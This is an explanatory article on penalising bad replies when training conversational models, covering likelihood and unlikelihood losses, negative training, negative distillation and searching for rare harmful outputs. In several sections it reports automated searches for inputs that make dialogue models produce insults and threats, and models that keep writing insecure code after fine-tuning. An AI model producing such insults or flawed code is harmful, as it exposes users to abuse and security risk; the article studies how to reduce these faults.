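# Training conversational models with penalties for bad responses

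## Why good examples alone leave faults in a conversational model

A conversational model is a language model that writes the next reply in a dialogue. Developers train it mostly by imitation, adjusting it to make text that people wrote, including dialogues, more probable. Training with penalties also makes bad replies, such as contradictions, insults and empty stock phrases, less probable. Each example consists of a context and a reply. It is positive if the model should become more likely to give that reply in that context, and negative if it should become less likely to. Researchers have built penalties of this kind for dialogue since 2019 to reduce the faults that remain after imitation.

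### How a model picks its next word

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network reads all the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add up to one. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

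For example, a speaker's text so far might be "I am a vegetarian. For dinner I had". To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that only four words can come next.

| Next word | Logit | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| steak | 1.39 | 0.40 | contradicts the first sentence; the negative |
| tofu | 1.10 | 0.30 | fits |
| soup | 0.69 | 0.20 | fits |
| gravel | 0.00 | 0.10 | nonsense |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. "Steak" follows "for dinner I had" in plenty of human text, and a model can learn that pairing better than it learns what vegetarians eat.

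Decoding is the rule for picking a token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here steak. Beam search keeps several partial replies, extends each with every possible token and retains the highest-scoring results. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so steak comes up four times in ten and gravel one time in ten. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that developers of large models mostly sample because greedy text is generic and often repetitive. But with unrestricted sampling, the many improbable tokens together come up often enough to produce odd sentences.

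Developers therefore adjust how tokens are drawn. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of steak rises to 0.53 and that of gravel falls to 0.03; at 2, steak falls to 0.33 and gravel rises to 0.16. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, it drops gravel, and steak is then drawn 44% of the time. Both methods remove only the least probable tokens, so a bad word at the top of the list stays and becomes more likely.

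### What likelihood training counts

Likelihood training, also called maximum likelihood estimation, takes a context x and the reply y₁, y₂, … that a person wrote to it, and minimises

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) give the loss in this form for dialogue in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the token the person wrote next. If the person wrote "tofu" and the model gave it a probability of 0.30, the term is −log 0.30, or 1.20. At a probability of 0.60, it would be 0.51. During training, the model always continues from the person's words and never from its own, which is called teacher forcing.

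That sum has no terms for steak, soup or gravel, but they lose probability when tofu gains it. In the gradient given in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019), the push on each logit equals the target (1 for the human token, 0 for the rest) minus the token's current probability. Tofu gets +0.70, steak −0.40, soup −0.20 and gravel −0.10. Steak gets the largest downward push because it had the highest probability, not because it is wrong. If soup had been at 0.40 and steak at 0.20, soup would have gotten the larger push and the loss would have been the same.

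The standard measures share this blindness. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, which equals the inverse of the text's probability, normalised for length:

perplexity = p(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave every token of a text a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. In the example, the perplexity on the single word "tofu" is 1/0.30, or about 3.3, whether the model gives the 0.40 probability to "steak" or "soup". Jurafsky and Martin caution against comparing the perplexities of models that split text into tokens differently.

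F1 measures word overlap between a generated reply and a human reference. Precision is the share of generated words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of reference words that occur in the generated reply, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "for dinner I had tofu", the reply "for dinner I had steak" scores 0.80 on F1 and "I made soup" scores 0.25. This weakness also showed in a contest where chatbots made small talk as assigned characters, described in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019). A program that always answered "i am you to do and your is like" would have scored 19.6 out of 100 on F1, while the best entrant scored 19.5. A gain or loss of a point or two is therefore poor evidence that replies have improved or that a penalty has done harm.

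### The faults that remain

Welleck and colleagues measured repetition in a model trained by likelihood on Wikipedia articles. With greedy decoding, 43% of the word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Its top predictions on held-out text contained about 11,600 distinct words, while the human text contained 18,900. The researchers attribute much of this to two properties of the loss. It fits the whole distribution and puts little weight on which token ranks first, although greedy decoding and beam search depend on that ranking. It also scores one token at a time after a human-written beginning, so it doesn't measure the errors that accumulate when a model continues its own text.

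Stock phrases have a related explanation, which *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives for mathematical reasoning. Suppose n kinds of context are equally common, and each has its own right step. In the training data, the right step appears with probability 1 − p, and an easy step that is the same in every context appears with probability p. A model that cannot tell the contexts apart minimises its loss by giving the easy step probability p and each right step (1 − p)/n. If p is 0.3 and there are five kinds of context, each right step gets 0.14. Greedy decoding then always picks the easy step, although it appears only 30% of the time in the data. In mathematics, the easy step might be to restate a known fact. The same arithmetic seems to apply to conversation, where "I don't know" suits many questions and an informative answer suits one.

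A model trained only on good examples can still contradict itself, because two contradictory sentences can each be probable. Dinan and colleagues quote a chatbot that followed "i work as a snowboard instructor" with "i work for a food company". Even the best competition entrants often failed to stay consistent over a few turns, and Dinan and colleagues believe this lowered their scores from human judges.

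Larger models and better data have since reduced these faults but not removed them. Pipis and colleagues found that several instruction-tuned models hardly loop at all, but small reasoning models still do. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got stuck in 30% of its answers to competition problems, compared with 4% for its 32-billion-parameter teacher. Higher temperatures broke the loops but left the small model's answers much longer than the teacher's, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap.

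*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Google's Gemma 3 12B with human text. The name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often in the model's stories, and one three-word cliché about a hammering heart appeared nearly 1,200 times as often.

Consistency is harder to judge. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models keep to an assigned character less well as a conversation goes on. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven recent models a standing instruction, such as to answer in exactly three bullet points, and checked several turns later whether they still followed it. Across 125 probes per model, the rate of both answering the new request and keeping the instruction ranged from 62.4% to 100%. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still restate the instruction when asked separately, so the information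 was still available to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse than the other six models. The test also measures obedience to a user's instruction, which is related to self-contradiction but not the same.

Imitation is not the only cause of these recent results. Developers now train models in three stages, as Jurafsky and Martin describe. The first two, pretraining and instruction tuning, use the likelihood loss. The third uses preference pairs, each a preferred and a rejected reply to the same context, so many current assistants have already been trained on negative examples of a sort. Paech and colleagues cite evidence that this third stage itself makes a model's output less varied.

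### Blocking a reply or training it away

One remedy is to leave the model unchanged and either discard its bad replies with a filter or use a second model, a re-ranker, to pick the best of several candidates. Both methods can only choose among the replies the first model produces. If the vegetarian model writes three candidates and a perfect re-ranker rejects both steak and gravel, all three will still be bad one time in eight, and the model has to write three replies for each one it sends. Li and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to re-rank replies with a contradiction detector, which helped systems that select from ready-made replies but not systems that generate their own. Crude blocking, such as a ban on repeated word sequences, also removes the repetitions that people naturally use.

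A penalty in training changes the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. The best-known form is the unlikelihood loss, which adds −log(1 − p) for an unwanted token of probability p. The extra work is done once, during training, but the same update can damage replies that were fine.

Paech and colleagues tried suppressing the same phrases during sampling and through training. When a listed phrase appears, their sampler backs up to its start, lowers the probability of its first token and draws again. This removed every listed phrase from Gemma's stories without hurting their quality, but slowed generation by 69% to 96%. Training the model against the phrases with a loss that keeps all other logits close to their old values removed 83% to 92% of them, and writing quality stayed within 1% of the original. A standard preference-pair method removed a similar share, 80% to 82%, but lowered writing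 quality by 6 to 15 points out of 100.

### Why a warning does not turn bad text into a negative example

It would be simpler to include bad replies in the training text, labelled as examples not to imitate. Enkhbayar (2025) tested this idea on computer code in *Learning from Negative Examples*. He fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on clean code mixed with material about security flaws, and varied how that material was framed. He then asked for database queries, file operations and login code, and counted the outputs that contained the flaws.

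| Training material | Outputs with the flaw | Outputs with warning text |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 0% |
| Flawed code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Flawed code under warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about the flaws, without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing mentions in fiction or news | 23.3% | 0% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

The warning made almost no difference, and the model reproduced the warning as well. Telling the fine-tuned model to write secure code did not help either. Telling it in the prompt that its training might be compromised did bring the rate to zero, but a developer would have to know about the problem to do this.

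The likelihood formula explains most of these faults. The loss treats every token in a document as a positive example, even when the document says "do not use this" and then shows flawed code. Similarly, training on the sentence "a vegetarian would never say: for dinner I had steak" raises the probability of "steak" after "for dinner I had".

The study is small, covering only code and models of up to three billion parameters. Enkhbayar does not state how many outputs he counted, but all six flaw rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which would be consistent with 30 outputs per condition. At that sample size, the warned and unwarned models differ by two outputs, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the warning. The jump from 16.7% to 76.7% is too large for the small sample to cast doubt on it.

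Other framings do work. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of the training text. The operator later generates text after the "good" marker and blocks the "bad" one. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) goes further and asks for the unwanted trait during training. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers in capitalised Spanish, each under the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction at test time, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training has less to change. This agrees with the gradient, which gives almost no push to a human token whose probability is already near 1.

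Both methods put the framing in the context, where the operator can change it at test time. Enkhbayar's model instead wrote its own warnings and then produced the flaw anyway. Inoculation also didn't remove every fault. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code under a prompt describing a malicious assistant, its general malicious behavior mostly disappeared, but it still wrote insecure code.

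### Where negative examples come from

A penalty needs a bad reply to act on, and researchers have found six main supplies.

- The model's own output. Researchers let the model talk and mark the faults, which guarantees mistakes that this model really makes. Li and colleagues penalise repeated word sequences found in this way.
- Human writers. People can invent a reply that sounds right and is wrong in a way no program would notice, at the price of their time.
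- Existing labels. Some datasets already mark pairs of sentences as consistent or contradictory, and Li and colleagues turn the contradictory pairs into negatives.
- Edits. Changing "tofu" to "steak" in a good reply yields a bad one that differs in a single word.
- Branching dialogues. Where a conversation can continue in several ways, a reply that belongs to one branch may make no sense in another.
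- User feedback. This may be a rating or a remark. Dinan and colleagues quote a person who had already mentioned a job when the chatbot asked about it, and who answered "I just told you silly".

Any of the six could supply the label on "steak", but none of them determines how its 0.40 probability should be redistributed. The four probabilities must add up to one, so any probability taken from "steak" has to go to "tofu", "soup" or "gravel". If the loss refers only to "steak", the rest of the training determines the split.

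## Negative training against malicious and stock replies

A chatbot can insult people even if its training data is polite. He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, trained small dialogue models on two friendly collections: technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, and recorded telephone conversations known as Switchboard. An automated search then found inputs that made some sentences from a hand-written list of insults and threats about as probable per word as ordinary human replies.

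In a follow-up, *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) tried to train a model not to give malicious replies or stock ones such as "I don't know". They found bad replies that the model itself produced, lowered the log-probability of each, and mixed in ordinary likelihood training so that the model could still converse. They knew of no earlier work that had trained a dialogue model this way.

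### From expected risk to a training step

Let c(x, y) be 1 if y is a bad reply to context x, and 0 otherwise. The expected risk is the probability that the model gives a bad reply, averaged over contexts:

R = Eₓ Σ_y p(y | x) c(x, y)

Lowering R requires its gradient, the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises R fastest. The derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, so ∇p = p ∇log p, and therefore

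∇R = Eₓ Σ_y p(y | x) c(x, y) ∇log p(y | x)

Because p(y | x) weights the sum, it is an average over the replies the model itself would give. A program can estimate it by letting the model reply to many contexts and taking a step for each bad reply:

θ ← θ − η ∇log p(y_bad | x)

Here θ is the parameters and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. This is the raw log-probability penalty, which is the likelihood step with its sign reversed. Reinforcement learning uses the same derivation with a reward in place of c.

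The experiments follow the derivation loosely. The malicious replies come from a list, so a rare insult gets the same full-strength step as a common one, whereas the formula would weight each by its probability. The derivation also treats c as fixed, but for stock replies c depends on how often the model gives the reply, which changes during training.

### The raw penalty in the vegetarian example

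Suppose the penalty applies to "steak". One step lowers the logit of "steak" by 1 minus its probability and raises every other logit by that word's probability, with both changes multiplied by the learning rate. The table uses a learning rate of 1, which is far too large for real training but makes the effect visible. The right half of the table repeats the step when the probability of "steak" has already fallen to 0.01.

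| Next word | Before | Logit change | After | Before (steak rare) | Logit change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steak | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.22 | 0.010 | −0.99 | 0.003 |
| tofu | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.41 | 0.495 | +0.50 | 0.553 |
| soup | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.25 | 0.330 | +0.33 | 0.312 |
| gravel | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.11 | 0.165 | +0.17 | 0.132 |

The first step works well only because the model already gave "tofu" a higher probability than "gravel". If their probabilities had been reversed, "gravel" would have gotten the largest boost.

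The second step shows a different problem. The push on "steak" is now 0.99, stronger than at the start, although there is almost nothing left to remove. The loss is log p, which is −4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and −6.9 at 0.001, and has no lower bound. Because "steak" has so little probability left, the step mostly moves probability among the other words, and "soup", a good answer, loses more than twice as much as "steak". *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that calls this shift toward the model's most likely words "probability squeezing".

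Used alone, the raw penalty ruins a model. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that this kind of training can make a network's weights and gradients grow without limit. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, tried it without any likelihood term and got purely disfluent text after a few steps. He and Glass found in early trials that they had to add the likelihood loss:

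L = L_negative + λ L_likelihood

They set λ to 0.1 or 1, depending on the experiment. The loss has no lower bound, but their procedure stops penalising a reply once it no longer counts as bad, which limits how far the loss can fall. The unlikelihood loss, covered in the next section, has a built-in lower bound.

### Malicious replies

The models in these experiments were recurrent networks with a single hidden layer of 600 units, tiny by current standards. Besides Ubuntu and Switchboard, He and Glass used OpenSubtitles, a collection of film subtitles that contains many insults. They wrote 500 malicious sentences for training and another 500 similar but not identical ones for testing. For example, the training list has "you are broken" and the test list has "are you broken".

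For each training sentence, the program searches for an input that makes the sentence probable. If it finds one, it alternates penalty steps with likelihood steps on human dialogue until the sentence's probability falls below a threshold. It goes through the list 20 times, searching for new inputs each time. In some runs, He and Glass added up to 2,000 machine-written paraphrases of the training sentences.

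A sentence counts as a hit if the search finds an input for which its words are more probable than the average word of a human reply in the test data. On Ubuntu and OpenSubtitles, every word must pass this threshold. On Switchboard, where few sentences met that standard, only the average log-probability of the sentence's words must pass it.

| Data | Training | Hits, training list | Hits, unseen list | Perplexity |
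|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | likelihood only | 16.4% | 12.6% | 59.5 |
| Ubuntu | 500 negatives | 0% | 2.0% | 60.4 |
| Ubuntu | with 2,000 paraphrases | 0.04% | 0% | 62.1 |
| Switchboard | likelihood only | 27.8% | 27.6% | 42.8 |
| Switchboard | 500 negatives | 3.8% | 13.4% | 42.9 |
| Switchboard | with 2,000 paraphrases | 1.3% | 2.6% | 43.5 |
| OpenSubtitles | likelihood only | 40.7% | 36.6% | 70.8 |
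| OpenSubtitles | 500 negatives | 5.8% | 12.2% | 77.9 |
| OpenSubtitles | with 2,000 paraphrases | 4.8% | 6.0% | 74.1 |

The effect carries over to unseen sentences, and adding paraphrases to the training list strengthens it a lot. On Switchboard, training on the original list only halved the hits on unseen sentences, while training on the list with paraphrases removed nine-tenths of them. Results were similar when the search was limited to inputs that resembled real messages.

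Negative training raised perplexity by at most 4.4% on Ubuntu and Switchboard. The effect on OpenSubtitles is hard to judge because perplexity rose by 10% with the original list but fell below the starting point in a run with 500 paraphrases, so much of the variation may be noise. Replies in ordinary conversation hardly changed. The ten best replies that beam search found before and after training overlapped by more than 90%.

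An insult can count as a hit even if a user is unlikely to see it. On Ubuntu, the threshold is about one in 59 per token, so a three-word insult and its end marker could count as a hit with a probability of only one in 12 million. Greedy decoding almost never produced a malicious sentence even before the penalty. The test also uses the same search as the training, and He and Glass note that a longer search finds slightly more hits. The result of zero hits on Ubuntu therefore means only that this search found none for sentences much like those in training.

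### Damage to common words and the end marker

Negative training lowers the probability of every token in a penalised sentence, including the harmless ones. Insults often contain words like "you" and "are", and He and Glass found that these words became improbable even in normal text, especially when λ was small. Their fix, frequent word avoiding, does not penalise the most frequent tokens in the malicious list: "you", "i", "me", "are", "to", "do" and the marker that ends a reply. In "i hate you", for example, only "hate" is then penalised.

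The repair is only partial, since almost every word in the test sentences still lost probability. In "i shall take my revenge", for example, He and Glass would have liked to penalise only the last three words. They leave open whether the method can teach a model to be polite.

In the experiments on stock replies, every negative example contained the end marker, so the model learned not to stop, and its replies became long and ungrammatical. Removing the penalty from the marker made replies extremely short, presumably because the other tokens were still losing probability to it. He and Glass settled on a tenth of the normal penalty for the marker.

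Zhang and colleagues propose a more general fix, which specifies where the bad token's probability should go. Their target is the original distribution with the bad token set to zero and the other tokens scaled up in proportion. In the vegetarian example, that gives tofu 0.50, soup 0.33 and gravel 0.17. At positions without a bad token, the target is the original distribution.

They compared this with the raw penalty on a model that writes replies to online comments, using a classifier to mark toxic words. The raw penalty, combined with likelihood training on the remaining words of the model's own replies, cut toxic replies from 8.2% to 1.8%. But obvious word repetitions rose from 16 to 287, and only 2% of replies were unchanged. One version of the targeted method cut toxicity to 1.0%, with 21 repetitions and 40% of replies unchanged. The comparison does not exactly reproduce negative training,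 which mixes in human replies. The targeted method also needs a second copy of the model during training and labels for individual words. As "gravel" shows, it can make a bad word more common if nobody has flagged it.

### Stock replies

Boring replies are hard to recognise with a rule, so He and Glass penalise the narrower fault of giving exactly the same reply too often. During training, the model answers each context by greedy decoding, and the program counts how often each reply has appeared in the last 200 batches. If a reply exceeds a chosen share, such as 1%, the program penalises it and takes a likelihood step on the human reply to the same context.

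They measure the result by the share of the commonest reply, and by the entropy of the word sequences in all replies:

entropy = − Σ r(g) log r(g)

where r(g) is the share of sequence g among all sequences of the same length. It is higher when replies use many different sequences about equally often. The table gives entropy for three-word sequences; two-word sequences show the same pattern.

| Data | Replies from | Commonest reply | Entropy | Perplexity |
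|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | likelihood training | 4.4% | 5.92 | 59.5 |
| Ubuntu | negative training | 1.3% | 7.55 | 60.1 |
| Ubuntu | people | 1.1% | 11.32 | – |
| Switchboard | likelihood training | 37.4% | 2.42 | 42.8 |
| Switchboard | negative training | 9.8% | 6.03 | 44.3 |
| Switchboard | people | 10.0% | 9.65 | – |
| OpenSubtitles | likelihood training | 20% | 4.59 | 70.8 |
| OpenSubtitles | negative training | 0.6% | 8.13 | 75.7 |
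| OpenSubtitles | people | 0.47% | 10.98 | – |

The share of the most common reply, which the penalty targets directly, fell almost exactly to the human level. Replies also became more varied, but were still far less varied than human ones. Most of the repetition remained, as phrases shared between different replies. If the logarithms are natural, the Switchboard entropies correspond to about 11 equally common three-word sequences before negative training, 420 after it and 15,500 in human replies.

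Changing only the decoding method produced about as much variety. This method lowers the scores of replies that are probable regardless of context, and it reached an entropy of 6.23 on Switchboard and 9.08 on OpenSubtitles. But the most common reply still made up 23% of replies on Switchboard and 3.6% on OpenSubtitles. The method also didn't help on Ubuntu and was difficult to tune.

He and Glass also asked four people to compare replies from before and after negative training, using 300 pairs per collection. The judges preferred the new reply in 36.4% of cases and the old one in 18.3% on Switchboard, 21.3% and 14.0% on Ubuntu, and 22.6% and 19.0% on OpenSubtitles. The rest were ties. He and Glass call the margin significant on all three, but the OpenSubtitles gap is about 11 replies, which chance could easily produce.

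The Switchboard result is good evidence that the penalty improved individual replies as well as reducing the number of repeated ones, but weaker evidence that it improved conversation. He and Glass acknowledge that some of the new replies have nothing to do with the context. When a speaker mentioned that some cats were long haired, the old model answered "i do n't know" and the new one "i 've been in a very very good shape". Lower frequency thresholds gave still more variety, but also long or ungrammatical replies.

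### A teacher of stock replies

A model can easily avoid a penalty on exact repetition. Li, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, reran negative training on a transformer, a larger network, and found that the model often wrote a stock sentence followed by nonsense. One reply began "I see. Is a part of the most important things." The nonsense makes each reply unique, so counting how often replies recur doesn't detect the stock sentence. BLEU-4, a standard measure of overlap with human replies, fell from 0.395 to 0.183 on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations.

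He and Glass had seen no such fall in BLEU. The two teams used different networks and mostly different data, but a difference in how they treated the end marker may also explain part of the conflict, because the long replies resemble those He and Glass got before they exempted the marker from the penalty. When Li, Feng and colleagues switched to beam search with a length penalty, which produced shorter replies, BLEU recovered to 0.334, compared with 0.372 for likelihood training.

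Their alternative, negative distillation, replaces the frequency count with a second model. They first score each reply in the training data by the variety of contexts it follows:

H(r) = − Σ_q p(q | r) log p(q | r)

where p(q | r) is the share of the reply's appearances that follow context q. Stock replies such as "I don't know" score high. They then train a "negative teacher" by ordinary likelihood on the highest-scoring half of the data. Given any context, this teacher produces a dull reply suited to it.

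The student, the model meant for use, learns from all the data and also moves away from the teacher. At each position i, the penalty covers every token k in the vocabulary, in proportion to the teacher's probability for it:

L = − Σᵢ Σₖ p_teacher(k) log(1 − p_student(k))

Two more terms push the student's internal activations and attention scores away from the teacher's. The combined penalty weight starts at about 1%, rises to 100% after 25,600 steps and then declines. At the peak, the student briefly trains only on the penalties.

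On DailyDialog, the share of distinct three-word sequences rose from 5.8% to 14.5%, while BLEU-4 fell only slightly, from 0.395 to 0.388. Three judges compared replies to 50 contexts. They found the new replies more informative than the likelihood-trained model's in 77% of cases and less informative in 4%, with fluency about equal. Compared with replies from negative training, they preferred the new ones for fluency in 91% of cases and found the two about equally informative. A gap that large is convincing despite the small sample.

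When Li, Feng and colleagues penalised random dull replies instead of the teacher's, the share of distinct sequences fell to 1.7%, well below the starting point, so a negative example has to fit its context. The share was still 10.8% when they removed the penalty on token probabilities, but only 6.8% when they removed the penalty on internal activations. Most of the gain therefore came from changing the network's internal activations, and less from penalising bad words.

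A dull or careless teacher still uses ordinary grammar, so penalising its responses can again penalise common words. In *Negative Self-Distillation*, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) address this automatically in models that solve mathematics problems. They prompt a copy of the model to reason badly, for instance as a careless solver, and penalise a token only if that prompt makes it more probable. Punctuation and function words therefore mostly escape the penalty. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on model size. The method extends frequent word avoiding by testing each token in context instead of using a fixed list, but Pei and colleagues did not try it on conversation.

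### Finding bad replies that have become rare

With the expected-risk formula, training can penalise a bad reply only after the model produces it. If only one reply in a million is bad, a program would have to generate about a million replies to find one. Across billions of messages, failures this rare would still reach thousands of users.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to find them. A reward model, which scores replies, supplies a reward r(x, y), and the second model learns to imitate the distribution

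σ(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) e^(−β r(x, y))

The distribution σ favours replies that score badly but that the main model might still give. Suppose the main model's probability for "steak" has fallen to 0.01, the reward for "steak" is −2, the reward for every other word is 0, and β is 2. The exponential multiplies the weight of "steak" by about 55, which raises its probability under σ to 0.36, so about one draw in three gives a negative example. Since the second model only approximates σ, the program uses importance sampling, which weights each draw by the ratio of its probability under σ to its probability under the second model.

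The main model then trains with standard reinforcement learning, which raises the average reward, and the raw log-probability penalty on the bad replies at the same time. Zhao and colleagues chose the raw penalty because it stays strong on rare replies, whereas the bounded penalty weakens. This strength makes the loss dangerous for common use, but it is an advantage here as long as the reinforcement learning term keeps the model fluent.

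In a toy test with one prompt and two-token outputs, the researchers could calculate the total probability of swear words exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then stalled, while the new method kept lowering it at the same average reward. They then trained models of 135 million and one billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them hostile. The new method gave a better trade-off between average reward and the rate of very bad replies, even with half as many updates to the main model. Models trained with it also seemed to resist automated attacks better, although the researchers tried only ten attack prompts.

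The evidence that the method improves conversation is limited, because the reward model used to guide training is also used to identify bad replies. The method's advantage depends on training almost to convergence. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, standard methods given twice as many updates did better. Zhao and colleagues expect the search for bad replies to be harder with models that already behave well, because these models produce few to learn from. The second model is also hazardous, because its training makes it produce harmful text.

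Importance sampling can measure rare failures as well as supply negative examples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes drawing replies from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweighting them to estimate how often the original model would fail. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a failure rate of about one in 10,000. Plain sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many samples to do the same.

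## Unlikelihood training against repetition, copying and overused words

The raw log-probability penalty pushes hardest on a bad word that has almost disappeared. The unlikelihood loss, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, pushes hardest on a bad word that is still probable. For an unwanted token c with probability p(c), it adds this term to the training loss:

L_UL = − log(1 − p(c))

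The term is 0.51 when p(c) is 0.40, 0.01 when p(c) is 0.01, and zero when p(c) is zero, so it has a lower bound, unlike log p. Welleck and colleagues designed the loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. Li and colleagues adapted it to dialogue, with separate penalties for copying from the context, repetition within a reply and overuse of common words.

### How the penalty moves probability

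At a learning rate of 1, one training step on this loss lowers the logit of the unwanted token by p(c) and raises the logit of every other token i by

p(i) × p(c) / (1 − p(c))

These are the changes from the raw penalty, scaled by p(c) / (1 − p(c)). In the vegetarian example, "steak" has a probability of 0.40, so the factor is two-thirds.

| Next word | Before | Logit change | After | Before (steak rare) | Logit change | After |
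|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steak | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.010 | −0.010 | 0.010 |
| tofu | 0.30 | +0.20 | 0.38 | 0.495 | +0.005 | 0.496 |
| soup | 0.20 | +0.133 | 0.24 | 0.330 | +0.003 | 0.330 |
| gravel | 0.10 | +0.067 | 0.11 | 0.165 | +0.002 | 0.165 |

Once "steak" is rare, the unlikelihood loss pushes it down by only 0.01, compared with 0.99 under the raw penalty, and the probabilities of the other words stay about the same. If "steak" had a probability of 0.90, the unlikelihood loss would push it down by 0.90 and the raw penalty by only 0.10. The unlikelihood loss therefore suits repetition, because a model stuck in a loop gives the next repeated word a very high probability, but it suits rare insults less well.

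"Gravel" rises too, because the loss contains no information about which words are good. Likelihood training can correct this if a person's next word is available for the same position. If the person wrote "tofu" and the penalty weight α is 1, adding the two losses pushes "tofu" up by 0.90, "steak" down by 0.80, "soup" down by 0.07 and "gravel" down by 0.03. The remaining words rise only if p(c) is greater than 1/(1 + α). This threshold is 0.5 when α is 1 and about 0.001 when α is 1,000, so a heavy penalty raises "gravel" almost every time.

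### Repetition in continuations of Wikipedia articles

Welleck and colleagues tried two versions of the loss. The token-level version works on human-written text and, at each position, penalises every word that has already appeared, except the one that comes next. Common words appear early in almost any text, so this version also makes them less probable.

The sequence-level version applies the loss to text the model generates. The model generates 100 words by greedy decoding from the first 50 words of a passage, and the loss penalises each word that belongs to a repeated sequence. Generating text during training is slow, but 1,500 updates were enough. About half of them used this loss, and the rest used the loss from the model's earlier training.

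| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| likelihood only | 44.2% | 25.6 |
| token-level penalty | 28.3% | 26.9 |
| sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 25.4 |
| both penalties | 5.8% | 26.7 |
| human text | 0.6% | – |

The sequence-level penalty helped more than the token-level one and did not worsen perplexity. Crowdworkers compared pairs of continuations and found the text from the model trained with both penalties more natural than the likelihood model's in 82% of cases. With the token-level penalty alone, the figure was 57%, a preference that could be due to chance.

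Sampling removes most of this repetition without any extra training. With nucleus sampling at a cumulative probability of 0.9, only 1.5% of the likelihood model's four-word sequences were repeats. Crowdworkers preferred the model with both penalties, decoded by beam search, to this sampled text in 59% of comparisons, but the margin was not statistically significant. Language researchers preferred it in 83% of comparisons, but they made only a limited number of judgements. The evidence that the penalties beat good sampling is much weaker than the evidence that they beat beam search on an unpenalised model.

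Welleck and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 with the sequence-level penalty. Repeats fell from 50.6% to 4.2%, and perplexity from 20.8 to 18.5. But likelihood fine-tuning on the same articles lowered perplexity to 15.8, so the penalised model may not have gained the full benefit of the new data.

### Three penalties for dialogue

Li and colleagues write the loss in a general form that covers all their penalties:

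L = L_likelihood + α L_UL

L_UL = − Σₜ Σ_c β(c) log(1 − p(c | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

The context x includes the earlier turns and any character description or background text, and y is the reply. The inner sum runs over the candidate set Cₜ, the tokens to penalise at position t. The scale β(c) sets how strongly the loss penalises each candidate c, and α sets the weight of the whole penalty relative to likelihood training.

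For all three faults, the model generates a reply to a context from the training data, and the penalty applies to that reply. At each position, only the token the model generated can be penalized. There is no human-written word for that position, so likelihood training can make a word such as "gravel" less likely only indirectly, through examples elsewhere in the data.

The copying penalty applies to each token in a word sequence that already appears in the context. Suppose the penalty looks for short sequences, such as three words. If the character description reads "I love hiking in the mountains" and the model replies "I love hiking in the rain", the penalty covers "I love hiking in the". The repetition penalty applies to each token in a sequence that appeared earlier in the same reply, such as the second "I like soup" in "I like soup and I like soup". Both penalties use a scale of 1.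 They penalise every copy or repeat, including those a person would naturally make, so only the penalty weight and the length of training determine how much repetition remains.

The vocabulary penalty, by contrast, has a human target. The program keeps a running count of the model's tokens over a recent stretch of training, such as the last 256 batches, and compares each token's share with its share in human text:

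β(c) = p_model(c) × log(p_model(c) / p_human(c))

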